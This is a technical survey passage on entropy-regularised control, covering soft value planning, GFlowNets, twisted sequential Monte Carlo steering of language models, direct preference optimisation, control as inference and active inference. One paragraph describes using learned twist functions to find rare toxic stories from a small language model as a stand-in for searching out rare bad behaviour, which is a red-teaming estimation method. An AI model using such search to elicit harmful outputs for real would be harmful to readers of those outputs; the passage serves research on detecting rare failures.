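Neural networks come with few guarantees, but stronger ones are available when the agent can query a simulator freely. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (Grill, Domingues and colleagues, 2019) presents SmoothCruiser, an algorithm that estimates the soft value of a single state. It allows random transitions, a discount factor and infinitely many states, but only finitely many actions. The number of simulator calls it needs to reach an accuracy of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Without regularisation, a standard method of the same kind needs about (1/ε)^log(1/ε) calls. Ignoring constants, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies SmoothCruiser's calls by ten thousand and the standard method's by about eight million.

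The saving comes from the smoothness of the log-sum-exp. Near any rough estimate of the Q-values, a linear approximation has an error proportional to β times the square of the estimate's error. For fixed β, the algorithm needs the Q-values only to within about √ε to get the soft value to within ε. The slope of the approximation is the Boltzmann policy, so the algorithm estimates the remaining correction by sampling one action from that policy and following it. A maximum has a kink wherever two actions tie for the highest value, and a linear approximation is poor there.

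The exponent of 4 doesn't depend on the discount factor. For the unregularised problem, a known lower bound has an exponent of 1/log(1/γ), which is about 100 at γ = 0.99. The comparison is slightly unfair because the two exponents apply to estimating different values. Making those values agree requires a large β, at which point SmoothCruiser loses its advantage. Grill and colleagues call the algorithm impractical in most situations because it makes so many recursive calls. It is interesting because it shows why entropy makes planning easier.

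### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object, such as a molecule, one piece at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object x with probability w(x)/Z, where w(x) is a positive score and Z is the sum of all the scores. GFlowNet papers call w(x) the reward, but in this report the reward is log w(x), with β = 1.

In the version called trajectory balance, the program learns Z directly, as an adjustable number. It also trains a forward policy P_F, which adds pieces, and often a backward policy P_B, which gives the probability that a particular piece was the last one added. For each construction sequence τ ending in x, the loss is

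[ log Z + log P_F(τ) − log w(x) − log P_B(τ | x) ]²,

where P_F(τ) and P_B(τ | x) are products over the steps. If the loss is zero for every sequence, the sampler is exact and the learned number is the true partition function.

The backward policy is there because a program can often build the same object in several orders. Suppose two objects have equal scores, but the first can be built in two ways and the second in one. An agent with an entropy bonus and a reward only at the end produces the first object two-thirds of the time, just as the agent in Rahme and Adams' decision tree favoured the branch with more endings. Researchers had concluded from this that GFlowNets and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning agree only when each object has a single construction path.

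Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) remove the restriction in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* by giving the agent a reward of log P_B at every intermediate step. Each of the two routes then has weight ½, which gives the correct total of 1. They prove that, for any fixed backward policy, the optimal policy of this modified problem is the GFlowNet's forward policy. The soft value of a partial object is the logarithm of the "flow" through it, which is the total unnormalised weight of the sequences that pass through it. The soft value of the empty object is log Z. The shortfall formula holds unchanged. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) proves the same equivalence for constructions that can return to an earlier state.

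Standard soft Q-learning methods can therefore train a GFlowNet. Tiapkin and colleagues tested one that adds a KL penalty for changing the policy too fast between updates. On grids small enough to compute Z exactly, it approached the right distribution faster than three existing GFlowNet methods when all four used the same fixed backward policy. The three improved when they could also learn the backward policy, and one then outperformed the soft Q-learning method in some cases. In a molecule-design task with about 10¹⁶ states, the soft Q-learning method found more distinct high-scoring molecules than the other three, but its correlation with the true scores was only similar to the best of theirs. Each grid result is an average of three runs.

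In practice the loss never reaches zero. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) bound the resulting error in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*. The sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler and its target, one in each direction, is at most a constant times √(C × loss), where C measures how badly the training data under-represent the places where the forward and backward flows disagree. If C stays fixed, cutting the loss by a factor of 100 cuts the bound by a factor of 10. They also show that the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, down to a floor set by what the network can represent.

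The rare reward shows why C matters. If every training example is a failure, the loss is zero for any Z above 0.999, as long as the policy gives the failures a probability of 0.999/Z and the rest to the unseen reward. Training can therefore reach zero loss while Z is wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

### Steering text as a model writes it

Instead of learning a new policy, one can leave a language model unchanged and use more computation each time it generates text. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) target the distribution that weights each complete text by its probability under the model times exp(βr). Sequential Monte Carlo builds K texts in parallel. At each step, it adds one token to each text, assigns the text a weight, then copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones.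 The product of the average weights across steps is an unbiased estimate of Z.

Usually only a finished text has a reward, so the program weighs unfinished texts with a "twist" function ψ. The weight at each step is the new text's ψ divided by the old text's ψ. The best ψ for a partial text is the average of exp(βr) over all its continuations, which equals exp(βV), where V is the text's soft value. If the program also draws each token in proportion to the model's probability times this ψ, every weight is constant and the estimate has no variance. Any other ψ leaves the target distribution unchanged but makes sampling less efficient.

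Zhao and colleagues learn ψ with a contrastive method that raises ψ on beginnings of texts drawn approximately from the target and lowers it on beginnings drawn from the distribution ψ currently implies. As a stand-in for finding rare bad behaviour, they looked for stories from a small story-writing model that a classifier rates as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Repeated sampling from the model can need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one, and importance sampling from the model generally found none. Copying and dropping partial texts using the learned ψ eventually produced tight bounds on log Z. Drawing the tokens with ψ produced tight bounds with far fewer samples, and copying and dropping then made no further difference because the tokens already reflected ψ.

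The same paper provides a check on such estimates. The sampled log Z is too low on average, by a KL divergence. With one exact sample from the target, the program can also compute an estimate that is too high on average, again by a KL divergence. If the two estimates nearly agree, the sampler is close to its target in both directions of the divergence, and the check doesn't require knowing Z. An exact sample is easy to get in small tests but often impossible to get where the check would be most useful.

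Later work differs mainly in where ψ comes from. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steers small language models towards sentences with a chosen grammatical construction. A designer can write ψ by hand, for instance to favour partial sentences that already contain words typical of the construction. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) learns a ψ that guides mathematical solutions step by step, without human labels, and reports better solutions and more efficient sampling. Its main drawback is speed, because reasoning steps differ in length and sampling has to pause until all the parallel texts finish a step.

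*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) expresses the accuracy required of ψ in terms of the Bellman error, ε, which is the largest relative mismatch between ψ for a partial text and the average ψ one step later. In the worst case, any method that only samples from the model and queries ψ needs time that grows at least as (1 + ε)^(2T/3) for texts of T steps. For 100 steps, that factor is about 2 when ε = 0.01 and about 5 × 10¹¹ when ε = 0.5. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, sequential Monte Carlo needs only polynomial time, roughly T² divided by the permitted error. The bound on that time also contains a factor of L⁶, where L is the most that one step can change ψ, and this factor is already a million when L = 10. The bound therefore shows how running time grows with text length but is unsuitable for setting a computing budget.

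### Steering images and other diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image, a protein or a text by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. A partly denoised image is like a partial text, and its soft value is (1/β) times the logarithm of the average of exp(βr) over the finished images that could follow from it. The sampler can change the probabilities of every random step, so the trajectory partition function is the right one here.

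Plain sequential Monte Carlo lets the model denoise as usual and corrects the result afterwards, which *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) identifies as its main weakness. The paper avoids this with a twist function, which guides each denoising step towards states that are likely to lead to better results. The ideal twist is infeasible to compute for high-dimensional images, so the method learns one from samples in stages. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) works with models that denoise discrete symbols, such as words or amino acids. These models have no quick formula for predicting the finished sequence, so methods usually estimate the soft value by simulating many completions at every step. The paper's method learns the twist beforehand, so the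 computation needed for estimation is done once, during training.

The target distribution also changes which noise the process starts from, favouring noise that leads to good images. A fine-tuned model that always starts from ordinary noise can't do this, so the best score it can achieve is the average of the starting points' soft values, while (1/β) log Z is the larger, exponentially weighted average of the same values. This is the same gap as the one between the soft value and the trajectory value in a random environment, with the starting noise corresponding to the coin.

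### Cancelling the partition function

Often Z itself isn't needed, because it cancels in the ratio of two outcomes' Boltzmann probabilities. Physicists have relied on this since 1953, when Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues simulated a fluid by proposing random changes and accepting each with a probability that depends only on the change in energy. Zhu and Lu apply the same method to language models. Their program generates a complete text guided by ψ, compares it with the last accepted text, and keeps one of the two. Guidance alone leaves an error unless ψ is perfect. The accept-or-reject step reduces this error, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

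Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the cancellation to training. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a human judgement of which is better. In a standard model of such judgements, a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt, r is an unknown reward and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The usual approach estimates r from the judgements and then fine-tunes the language model with a KL penalty, using the original model as π0.

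The rearrangement that proved the Gibbs principle offers a shortcut. For the optimal policy π*, the reward of any response is

r(x, y) = (1/β) log [ π*(y | x) / π0(y | x) ] + (1/β) log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which no computer can evaluate. Subtracting the rewards of the two responses removes it:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = (1/β) log [ π*(y₁ | x) / π0(y₁ | x) ] − (1/β) log [ π*(y₂ | x) / π0(y₂ | x) ].

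Training replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts that model until σ of this difference fits the human choices. This requires only the four probabilities, which a language model computes directly, so training needs no separate reward model, no sampling and no estimate of Z.

At β = 10, a response that people prefer 73% of the time has a reward advantage of 1, so the trained model must multiply the odds of that response over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This is a modest change per token when spread over a few hundred tokens.

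GFlowNets can similarly be trained without estimating Z. If the sampler is exact, log P_F(τ) − log w(x) − log P_B(τ | x) equals −log Z for every construction sequence τ. The training loss can therefore penalise the variance of this quantity across a batch of sequences. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) uses this loss and divides each sequence's contribution by its length, because longer sequences otherwise dominate training.

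Cancelling Z also removes information. The preference loss determines rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so it cannot show whether one prompt has better answers available than another, or how much reward the optimal policy would earn. It also leaves the probabilities of responses outside the data undetermined. Since only the ratio matters, a model can fit a judgement by making both responses less likely, provided that the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. The freed probability goes to responses that no one has compared, which the sum for Z(x) would have included.

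## Is this the same as control as inference or the free-energy principle?

Control as inference expresses the same calculation as entropy-regularised control in terms of probability, and in a deterministic environment it gives the same policy. The free-energy principle, a theory of how brains and organisms behave, uses the same formula for beliefs, but its usual rule for choosing actions adds a term for gathering information that a soft value doesn't contain. Some of the confusion arises because physics, statistics and control each have a quantity called free energy.

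### Three quantities called free energy

Suppose a statistician has data y with an unknown cause x. The prior p(x) gives the probability of each cause before seeing the data, and the likelihood p(y | x) gives the probability of the data under each cause. Bayes' theorem turns these into the posterior p(x | y), but it requires the evidence p(y), a sum over every possible cause that is often too large to compute. Variational inference avoids the sum by choosing a distribution q(x) that minimises the variational free energy,

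F(q) = KL(q ‖ p(x)) − Σ q(x) log p(y | x).

The rearrangement that proved the Gibbs principle also works here:

F(q) = −log p(y) + KL(q ‖ p(x | y)).

The variational free energy is therefore never below −log p(y), and it equals −log p(y) only when q is the exact posterior. Multiplying an agent's score by −β gives the control version:

KL(π ‖ π0) − Σ π(a) βr(a) = −log Z + KL(π ‖ π*).

The reference policy replaces the prior, βr replaces the log-likelihood, the Boltzmann policy replaces the posterior, and Z replaces the evidence. The agent has observed no data, and the reward function takes the place of the statistician's observation y.

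For example, suppose two causes are equally likely, and the observed data have probability 1 under the first and e⁻¹ = 0.368 under the second. The evidence is 0.684, its negative logarithm is 0.380, and the posterior probability of the first cause is 0.731. A belief split evenly between the causes has a variational free energy of 0.5, and a belief that is certain of the first has 0.693. The choice between rewards of 0 and −1 gives the same numbers, with the signs of the scores reversed.

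| | Helmholtz free energy | Variational free energy | Negative soft value, one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown or chosen | Microstate | Cause of the data | Action |
| Weight of each possibility | exp(−energy/kT) | Prior × likelihood | Reference probability × exp(βr) |
| Sum of the weights | Partition function | Evidence | Z |
| Temperature | Set by the heat bath | 1 | Usually set by the designer |
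| Supplied from outside | Energy levels | Data | Rewards |

Liu writes the variational free energy as just the KL divergence from the posterior. This omits −log p(y), so the same q minimises it, but the minimum is zero and doesn't give the evidence. Blumenthal and colleagues call the link between inference and equilibrium thermodynamics heuristic. A Helmholtz free energy limits the work a real system can do, whereas −log p(y) depends on the statistician's model and sets no such limit.

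### Treating success as an observation

Control as inference supplies the missing data by adding an invented observation at each step, a binary "optimality" variable O that equals 1 with probability exp(βr(s, a)). It then computes how likely each action is given that every O equals 1. In a choice between rewards of 0 and −1 at β = 1, O equals 1 with probability 1 for the better action and 0.368 for the worse one. If the two actions are equally likely a priori, Bayes' theorem gives the better action a posterior probability of 0.731.

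Over a whole trajectory, the probabilities multiply to exp(βR), so the posterior is the Boltzmann distribution over trajectories. The evidence, which is the probability that every step is optimal, is the trajectory partition function. In a deterministic environment, the probability that all steps from (s, a) onward are optimal is exp(βQ(s, a)), and the posterior policy is

p(a | s, all later steps optimal) = π0(a | s) exp( β [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] ).

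A probability can't exceed 1, so the construction requires rewards of zero or less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that replacing the optimality variable with a plain weight, exp(βr), removes this restriction. It also describes the approach as computation, not statistical inference. The approach is useful in practice because any method for approximating a posterior can be tried on control problems, and the same model can be used to find a policy from rewards or rewards from behaviour.

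No one observes optimality, and the exponential is there because it reproduces the soft value. Any other function would give a different policy.

When transitions are random, the plain posterior gives lucky transitions too much probability, and Levine corrects this by holding the transition probabilities fixed. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, explain why the correction is necessary. Finding the probability of each outcome, finding the single most likely outcome, and planning are all variational problems, but with different weights on the entropy terms. The types of inference that earlier researchers had used for planning work well only when the environment has little randomness.

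*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops optimality variables and puts a posterior on policies, with weights that depend on their expected returns. This averages over chance outcomes before comparing policies. In the lottery between a sure 0.6 and a fair coin paying 1 or 0, weights of exp(5 × expected return) give a 38% probability of choosing the coin, the same as the soft Bellman equation, whereas the trajectory posterior gives 79%.

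### An agent that doesn't know its environment

The soft Bellman equation takes the rewards and transition probabilities as given. A learning agent has only estimates, which it can improve by trying actions. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that control as inference ignores this uncertainty and the chance to reduce it. Its algorithms put the average estimated reward into the exponential, so they treat an action with a well-known reward of 0 the same as one whose unknown reward is equally likely to be 2 or −2.

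Their example has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives either 2 or −2 with equal prior probability, and every other action gives 0.999. The reward from action 2 is fixed, so trying it once reveals it. If the agent will face the choice more than a few times, it should try action 2 immediately. The regret (the shortfall from always taking the best action) is then 3 if the reward is −2 and 0 if it is 2, so the expected regret is 1.5.

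Soft Q-learning with a uniform reference gives action 2 a weight of 1, because its average reward is 0. With 100 actions and β = 5, the other weights add up to about 14,600. The agent therefore tries action 2 about once in 14,600 attempts, even though the probability that action 2 is the best is one half. About 99% of the agent's choices go to the 98 actions with reward 0.999, none of which can be the best. Lowering β makes the agent try action 2 more often, but even at the best β the regret grows in proportion to the number of actions.

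Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does much better. It draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs, acts as though that environment were real, and updates the beliefs with the result. Its average regret is 2 for any number of actions.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested a task called DeepSea. The agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and falls one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent can reach only by moving right every time. The number of episodes soft Q-learning needed grew exponentially with N, both with a table of values and with a small neural network. Thompson sampling scaled well in both cases.

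The paper accepts that the algorithms can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and that they are often easy to implement. It objects that words such as "posterior" and "optimality" suggest that the agent is reasoning about what it doesn't know, when the probabilities are only a device for computing a policy.

### Putting the uncertainty back

The paper's remedy is K-learning, which averages exp(β × value) over the agent's beliefs instead of exponentiating β times the average value. In the example with 100 actions and β = 5, the weight of action 2 becomes ½(e¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 11,000, and the agent tries it 43% of the time. At β = 10, this rises to 99%. The average regret is at most 2.2 for a suitable β.

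This is the same exponential average that overvalued the coin in the lottery. It was a mistake there because every toss is a new draw, so an optimistic agent keeps losing. When a reward is unknown but fixed, the agent can overestimate it only until it tries the action. K-learning is therefore optimistic about what the agent doesn't know and takes a plain average over the environment's randomness. In larger problems, it adds a bonus to each estimated reward and changes β on a set schedule. The bonus is proportional to β and shrinks with the number of visits. K-learning's regret bound matches the best one known for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

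*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines optimality literally, as the probability, given the agent's beliefs, that the best policy visits a particular state and takes a particular action there. Its example is a corridor where, at each state, the agent can leave or continue for a tiny negative reward. The reward at the far end is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

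With 20 moves to the end, soft Q-learning continues with probability ½ at each state and needs about a million episodes to get there. Choosing each action by its probability of being optimal, one state at a time, is just as slow. If the agent also conditions on having acted optimally so far, it reaches the end in two episodes on average, because continuing even once is optimal only if the far end gives a reward of 1, and then the agent should go all the way. Thompson sampling is equally fast, and the paper proves that its average behaviour is exactly the posterior over actions given optimal behaviour so far.

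The posterior is usually too hard to compute, so the paper approximates it with VAPOR. VAPOR maximises the expected reward plus an optimism bonus σ²/(2τ) and an entropy term weighted by τ. σ measures uncertainty about the reward, and τ is a temperature that VAPOR computes separately for each state and action. As the agent learns, σ shrinks and both extra terms fade. The entropy-regularised problems described so far keep a penalty of (1/β) × KL even when the environment is known, whereas VAPOR's temperature comes only from the agent's uncertainty. K-learning is nearly the special case in which every state and action has the same τ.

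On 57 Atari games, with five runs each, a simplified version of VAPOR needed about two-thirds as much play to reach the peak score of the same agent with ordinary entropy regularisation. This version sets each temperature to an uncertainty estimate from an ensemble of reward predictors, so the test supports the general idea more than the exact formula.

Later papers keep the optimality variables and add uncertainty to the model. *EUBRL* (2025) introduces a variable for whether the agent is uncertain. Optimality depends on the amount of uncertainty if the agent is uncertain, and on the estimated reward otherwise. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) studies slot machines whose hidden payout rates drift over time. In this setting the optimality posterior does produce exploration without a separate bonus, because the hidden rates are variables in the model and the posterior gives more weight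 to rates that would make future success likely.

That paper also replaces exp(βr) with a logistic function of the reward, so its posterior no longer matches the soft-optimal policy exactly. It scores each machine independently of the others, although the best choice in such problems depends on all the machines together. The problem therefore becomes easier partly because the paper has changed it.

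### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle starts from surprise, defined as −log p(o), where o is what an organism observes. An organism that survives keeps its observations within a familiar range, such as a normal body temperature, and so keeps surprise low. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise. According to the principle, perception lowers this bound by improving beliefs about hidden causes, and action lowers it by changing what the organism observes.

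Planning needs something more, because future observations haven't happened yet. Active inference, the theory of action built on the principle, scores a plan u by its expected free energy,

G(u) = −E[ log p̃(o) ] − E[ KL( Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | u) ) ].

The distribution p̃(o) describes the observations the agent prefers, so the first term resembles an expected cost. Q(x | u) is the agent's forecast of the hidden states under the plan u, and Q(x | o) is its belief after an observation o. The average KL divergence between them is the expected information gain. The agent favours plans with low G, typically choosing each with probability proportional to exp(−G).

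The standard example is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm. The agent initially considers both arms equally likely, and seeing the cue makes it certain, an information gain of log 2 = 0.693. It will therefore accept a plan that includes the cue even if the plan's expected log preference is up to 0.693 lower than that of a plan without it.

An agent that maximises only reward would also look at the cue, provided it plans how to use the answer, because a guaranteed reward is worth more than an even chance of one. O'Donoghue and colleagues' ideal agent tries the unknown action for the same reason. Such an agent values information only for the reward it will bring, whereas an agent that minimises expected free energy also values information that brings no reward.

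### Where the information term comes from

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference between the two frameworks to where they encode goals. Control as inference leaves the model of the world accurate and encodes goals in the probability of the optimality variable, which is a likelihood. Active inference encodes them in the agent's prior over observations, so the agent's model predicts that it will get what it prefers. Converting one into the other with Bayes' theorem introduces an information gain. If active inference instead encodes goals in the likelihood, its objective for a fully observed problem is the same as that of control as inference. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) reaches an equivalent formulation by starting from control with partial observations.

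A second paper questions whether the expected free energy follows from the free-energy principle at all. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, begin with the variational free energy, average it over future observations, and obtain what they call the free energy of the future:

E[ log Q(x | o) − log p̃(o, x) ].

The expected free energy uses Q(x | u), the belief before the observation, where the free energy of the future uses Q(x | o), so the two differ by exactly the information gain. The paper shows that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on the expected surprise, so minimising it pushes surprise down. The expected free energy is normally a lower bound, and it falls further below the expected surprise as the information gain increases. The paper concludes that the information term is built into the definition of the expected free energy.

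Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. Whether it does depends on where the goals are, as the following table shows. The table assumes exact beliefs, and "cost" means minus the expected log preference.

| | Goals in the prior over observations | Goals in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Cost − information gain | Cost |
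| Free energy of the future | Cost | Cost + information gain |

The paper compares the top left with the bottom right. If both objectives use the prior over observations, the free energy of the future neither rewards nor penalises gaining information. Control as inference corresponds to the top right. The criticism of the derivation still holds, because extending the variational free energy to the future doesn't by itself give a reason to explore.

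The paper proposes an alternative, the KL divergence between the agent's predicted and desired futures. This also contains the information gain, and it becomes the ordinary variational free energy once the observation has arrived, so one objective can cover both perception and planning.

Defenders derive the expected free energy differently. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) shows that, for systems that settle into a steady state, the expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a system's own future states. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which concerns preferred observations. Millidge and colleagues reply that one must then explain why an agent should minimise the steady state's free energy. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) defends the expected free energy as Bayes-optimal both in the sense used in decision theory, which concerns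 good outcomes, and in the sense used in experimental design, which concerns informative ones.

Being optimal in both senses doesn't guarantee much reward. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares active inference with learning algorithms that have proven regret bounds. A useful exploration bonus must be at least as large as the likely error in an estimated value. After n visits, that error shrinks as 1/√n, while the information gain about the environment's transitions shrinks as 1/n. After 10,000 visits, the error is roughly 0.01 and the information gain roughly 0.0001. An agent that adds a fixed multiple of the information gain to its rewards can therefore permanently give up on the best action, and on some problems its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

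Taking the square root of the information gain fixes this, and total regret then grows only with the square root of time. With a fixed reward function, the corrected agent still has a weaker guarantee than Bayes-UCBVI, a leading algorithm that sets its bonuses from uncertainty about values. The corrected agent has the stronger guarantee if an adversary chooses each new goal after seeing the agent's data, because the information gain doesn't depend on the goal. Kandemir and Çelikok also construct a case in which an agent that is curious about its observations keeps choosing a worse action because that action produces many different observations.

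### Writing the information term as a prior

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) try to recover the expected free energy from a single variational objective by adding "epistemic priors" to the agent's model. One prior favours plans that leave many future states open, another favours states with predictable observations, and a third favours observations that reveal how the environment works. Minimising the variational free energy of the enlarged model then means minimising the average expected free energy plus a complexity term, which penalises beliefs that depart from the model's predictions.

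The algebra shows that planning and perception don't need different objectives. But the epistemic priors depend on q, the distribution that the minimisation is supposed to find, so they aren't beliefs held in advance, as priors ordinarily are. The result shows that the information term can be written as a prior, but not why an agent should have that prior.

The table gives success rates on the three tasks used to test the objective: the T-maze, a "Reactivity Maze" with random transitions, and a grid where the agent must find a key and unlock a door.

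| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | Key and door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Correction for planning, no epistemic priors | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Plain inference | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Standard expected free energy | 100% | 61% | Too large to run |
| Sophisticated inference (tree search) | 100% | 94% | Too large to run |

The planning correction in the second row comes from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. In the T-maze, neither method without an information term ever visited the cue, so both guessed. The Reactivity Maze offers a safe reward of 0.33 or a reward of 1 at one of two goals. To get the 1 reliably, the agent must look at the cue and then react to a random position. The standard method scores fixed action sequences, which can't include a reaction, and visited the cue in only 66% of episodes. In the third task, the epistemic priors made no difference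 because the agent finds the key and door just by moving around.

*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) and *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) combine the two ideas by describing active inference as ordinary variational inference with two entropy corrections, one for planning and one for information. The planning correction cancels the entropy of the agent's policy, which turns the objective into expected reward. Control as inference with fixed transition probabilities keeps that entropy, so it gives the soft value. It has no information correction.

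### The KL term as the price of thinking

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's 2013 account needs neither optimality variables nor information-seeking. They argued that a decision-maker with limited resources starts from a default policy and deliberates to improve it, and that this deliberation carries a penalty of 1/β per unit of KL divergence from the default. The soft value is then the highest achievable expected reward after subtracting this penalty.

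Rejection sampling shows how much computation the Boltzmann policy can require. The agent draws an action from its default policy, accepts it with probability exp(β(r − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. The accepted actions follow the Boltzmann policy exactly, so acceptance is in effect an optimality variable that the agent actually observes. Suppose the default policy finds a reward of 1 once in a thousand attempts and otherwise gets nothing. At β = 1, the agent needs about 2.7 draws on average and has a 0.3% chance of getting the reward. At β = 5, it needs about 130 draws and has a 13% chance, and at β = 20, it needs about 1,000 draws and is almost certain to get the reward.

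Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani developed a related account in 2011 that penalises the information passing from the agent's surroundings to its actions. If the reference policy is the agent's own average behaviour, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action reveals about the state. For example, if two situations are equally likely and each has a different best action, an agent must take in one bit per decision to always choose correctly, but none if it ignores its situation. In this account the agent chooses its reference policy as well as its actions, whereas most soft value functions in control use a fixed reference.

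The KL divergence measures how far the final choice has moved from the default, which can differ from the work needed to make the choice. A chess player who thinks for an hour and then plays her usual opening has a KL divergence of zero, while a player who copies an unusual move from a book has a large KL divergence but has hardly thought.

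## What does the identity show about agents that learn?

The free energy in the identity is the negative of the best policy's score. A learning agent starts from some other policy and changes it by trial and error. The claim that the agent minimises free energy is therefore a theorem only about the target of training. It would take a separate argument to extend the claim to the course of training, the agent's observed behaviour, or the physics of the machine that runs the agent.

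### The course of training

Free energies describe the whole course of learning for one idealised method, the natural policy gradient run in infinitesimal steps from π0 on the plain reward. This method makes each action's probability grow at a relative rate equal to its advantage, so it passes through the soft-optimal policies, with training time in place of β. To show why, Müller and Cayci describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The expected reward is linear in these frequencies and the KL penalty is convex. Steepest ascent on a linear objective always passes through the optima of the penalised problem when distances are taken from the curvature of the convex penalty.

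Training that includes the KL penalty can follow the same curve of soft-optimal policies. In a single-decision problem, if training starts at π0, the policy at time t is soft-optimal at inverse temperature β(1 − exp(−t/β)), which rises from 0 towards β. If training starts from a policy that isn't soft-optimal at any inverse temperature, it generally gets close to the curve only towards the end.

Real algorithms take finite steps and estimate advantages from experience. *Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces* (Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) analyses one in which each update shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated advantage, with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. A critic estimates the values with a linear function. The estimates stay bounded when there are finitely many actions, but with infinitely many, the policy's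 KL divergence from the reference can grow without limit if the critic is inaccurate. The theorem that rules this out for one critic step per policy update requires 32γ² to be less than Γ², where Γ is at most (1 − γ)(1 − √γ). This fails for discount factors above about 0.11, and practitioners typically use 0.99. If the number of critic steps grows with the logarithm of the number of policy updates, the guarantee holds for any discount factor, but these proofs don't extend to neural networks.

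A physical system in a heat bath also lowers its free energy as it approaches the Boltzmann distribution, but in a different way. Blumenthal and colleagues describe the Fokker–Planck equation, the standard equation for randomly jostled particles, as steepest descent on a free energy, where the distance between two distributions depends on how far probability has to travel. Probability therefore moves only between neighbouring states. If a particle must cross an energy barrier 20 times the temperature to reach a deeper minimum, it waits roughly e²⁰ (about 500 million) times as long as a single attempt takes.

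Ridges don't affect the natural gradient, because it rescales each action's probability wherever the action lies. If an action with initial probability 0.001 has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0, its probability reaches one half at t = 6.9. But the rule needs the advantage of every action, which a learning agent has to discover, while the particle doesn't need them. The natural gradient on the plain reward passes through Boltzmann distributions at ever lower temperatures, like a system that cools slowly enough to stay in equilibrium. But a system suddenly put in contact with a colder bath usually passes through distributions that aren't Boltzmann at any temperature.

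### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Suppose someone watches an agent and finds a reward for which its behaviour is soft-optimal. This search always succeeds. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and define

r(s, a) = (1/β) log [ π(a | s) / π0(a | s) ].

If all next states have a soft value of zero, the partition function is Σ π0(a | s) exp(βr(s, a)) = Σ π(a | s) = 1, so the present state's soft value is also zero. The Boltzmann policy is then π0 exp(βr) = π. The argument works for any discount factor and any transition probabilities.

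For example, suppose an agent walks off a cliff nine times out of ten and otherwise stops, and the reference policy gives each action probability 0.5. At β = 1, the agent is soft-optimal for a reward of 0.59 for falling and −1.61 for stopping. A fair die is soft-optimal for a reward of zero if the reference is uniform. A policy that never takes some action would need a reward of minus infinity for that action, but policies with finite rewards can come arbitrarily close to it.

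*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves a more general result in the Shannon convention. In the KL convention it says that for any choice of a number v(s) for each state, the reward

r(s, a) = (1/β) log [ π(a | s) / π0(a | s) ] + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes π soft-optimal with soft values v, and no other reward does so with those values. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function has 40 numbers. The policy fixes 30 of them, and the other 10 are the values, one for each state.

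These choices matter once the environment changes. Suppose a walker at a junction turns left 88% of the time, and a bakery stands on the left-hand road. With a coin-toss reference, β = 1 and no discounting, a reward of 2 for either turning left or reaching the bakery would explain this. If the bakery moves to the right-hand road, the walker should still turn left 88% of the time under the first reward, but turn right 88% of the time under the second.

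The same paper proves that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Such a comparison also makes the claim about free energy testable, provided the observer must explain both behaviours with the same reward. The agent's policies in two environments give one equation for each state and action, with two unknown values for each state. With three or more actions there are more equations than unknowns, so most pairs of policies fit no common reward.

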